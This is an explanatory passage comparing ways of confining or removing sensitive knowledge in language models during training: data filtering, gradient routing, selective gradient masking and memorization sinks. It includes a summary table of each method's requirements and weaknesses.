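Because searching afterwards is unreliable, *LACUNA* suggests that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to particular weights from the start. The simplest alternative is to filter the unwanted text out before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

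Filtering leaves nothing in the model to find, but it depends on recognising the unwanted text. Checking billions of documents is expensive, and making the filter stricter lets less of the knowledge through but throws away more useful text. Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a developer who wants to give vetted biologists a more knowledgeable one has to train it separately.

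*Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, keeps the text and controls where the model learns it. In ordinary training, each weight changes in proportion to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

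A mask of 1 lets the text change the weight as usual, and a mask of 0 prevents any change. To make knowledge of weapons removable, a developer could reserve some weights for it and set the mask to 0 everywhere else whenever the model trains on text about weapons. After training, the developer would delete the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues did this with a small model trained on children's stories, routing stories about forests and trees into reserved neurons that they later removed. *LACUNA* uses the same kind of mask to plant its personal details.

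The method can work even when the developer labels only some of the target text. Cloud and colleagues call the reason absorption. For each token in a training text, the push on the score of the correct token is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives to that token. Suppose that the reserved weights have learned enough about weapons to raise p to 0.9. An unlabelled document about weapons then pushes with a strength of only 0.1, and the general weights learn little from it. If a filter had removed all the labelled documents, the model would know nothing about the subject when it met the one that the filter missed. With p at 0.1, the push would be 0.9, nine times as strong, and all of it would go into the general weights.

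Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Text on the target subject changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text that the developer has labelled harmless, those weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. The researchers removed one language from a model trained on synthetic stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing.

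They also trained the Wikipedia model further on biology to see how quickly the knowledge would return. It took seven times as many steps to get back to its original level as a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. This is a large improvement, but RMU's effects are easy to reverse, so a model that never saw the biology text is the better comparison. The models were also far smaller than current commercial ones, and the method may not work as well in a large model that can pick up a subject from a few missed documents.

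Neither form of routing suits a developer who doesn't know in advance which passages the model will memorize. Ghosal and colleagues designed memorization sinks for this case. Each training document has an identifier that switches on the same small set of neurons every time the document appears, in addition to the neurons that all documents share. Between repetitions, training on other documents tends to disturb what the shared neurons have learned about this one, but mostly leaves its own neurons alone. Word-for-word memory therefore builds up in the document's own neurons, while patterns common to many documents build up in the shared ones. Switching off all the document-specific neurons after training should leave the model's general abilities intact. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on real text with models of around a billion weights, and found that it isolated memorized text without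 preventing the models from learning general patterns.

The identifiers also limit what the method can remove. A novel that appears many times under one identifier is a good target. But if instructions for making a weapon appear in a thousand differently worded documents, the model will probably learn them in the shared neurons, because they are a pattern that many documents share.

| Method | What the developer needs before training | Where the target knowledge goes | Main weakness |
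|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Labels for nearly all the target text | Nowhere, except from text the filter misses | Missed text trains the whole model |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the target text | Reserved weights | Some knowledge may leak into other weights |
| Selective gradient masking | Labels, which may contain errors | Reserved weights | So far tested only in small models |
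| Memorization sinks | An identifier for each document | Neurons specific to that document | Content repeated in different words |

Masking also has drawbacks. *LACUNA*'s models memorized fewer personal details than models that could use all their weights, because each group had only 5% of the weights to learn with. Masking doesn't reduce computation either, since training has to compute the gradient for every weight before blocking most of the changes. *LACUNA* packs up to 32 masks into a single 32-bit number for each weight, which still takes about 28 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion weights. Deleting reserved weights at the end also removes capacity that the model could have used for something else.

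Deciding what counts as the target is harder. A model also learns chemistry, medicine and statistics from biology text. If a developer routes all of that text into the reserved weights, deleting them also removes some of this useful knowledge. Routing only the most dangerous passages preserves more of it, but the model may then learn enough biology in its general weights to work out part of what is missing. Separating the weights more cleanly does not help, because the subjects overlap.
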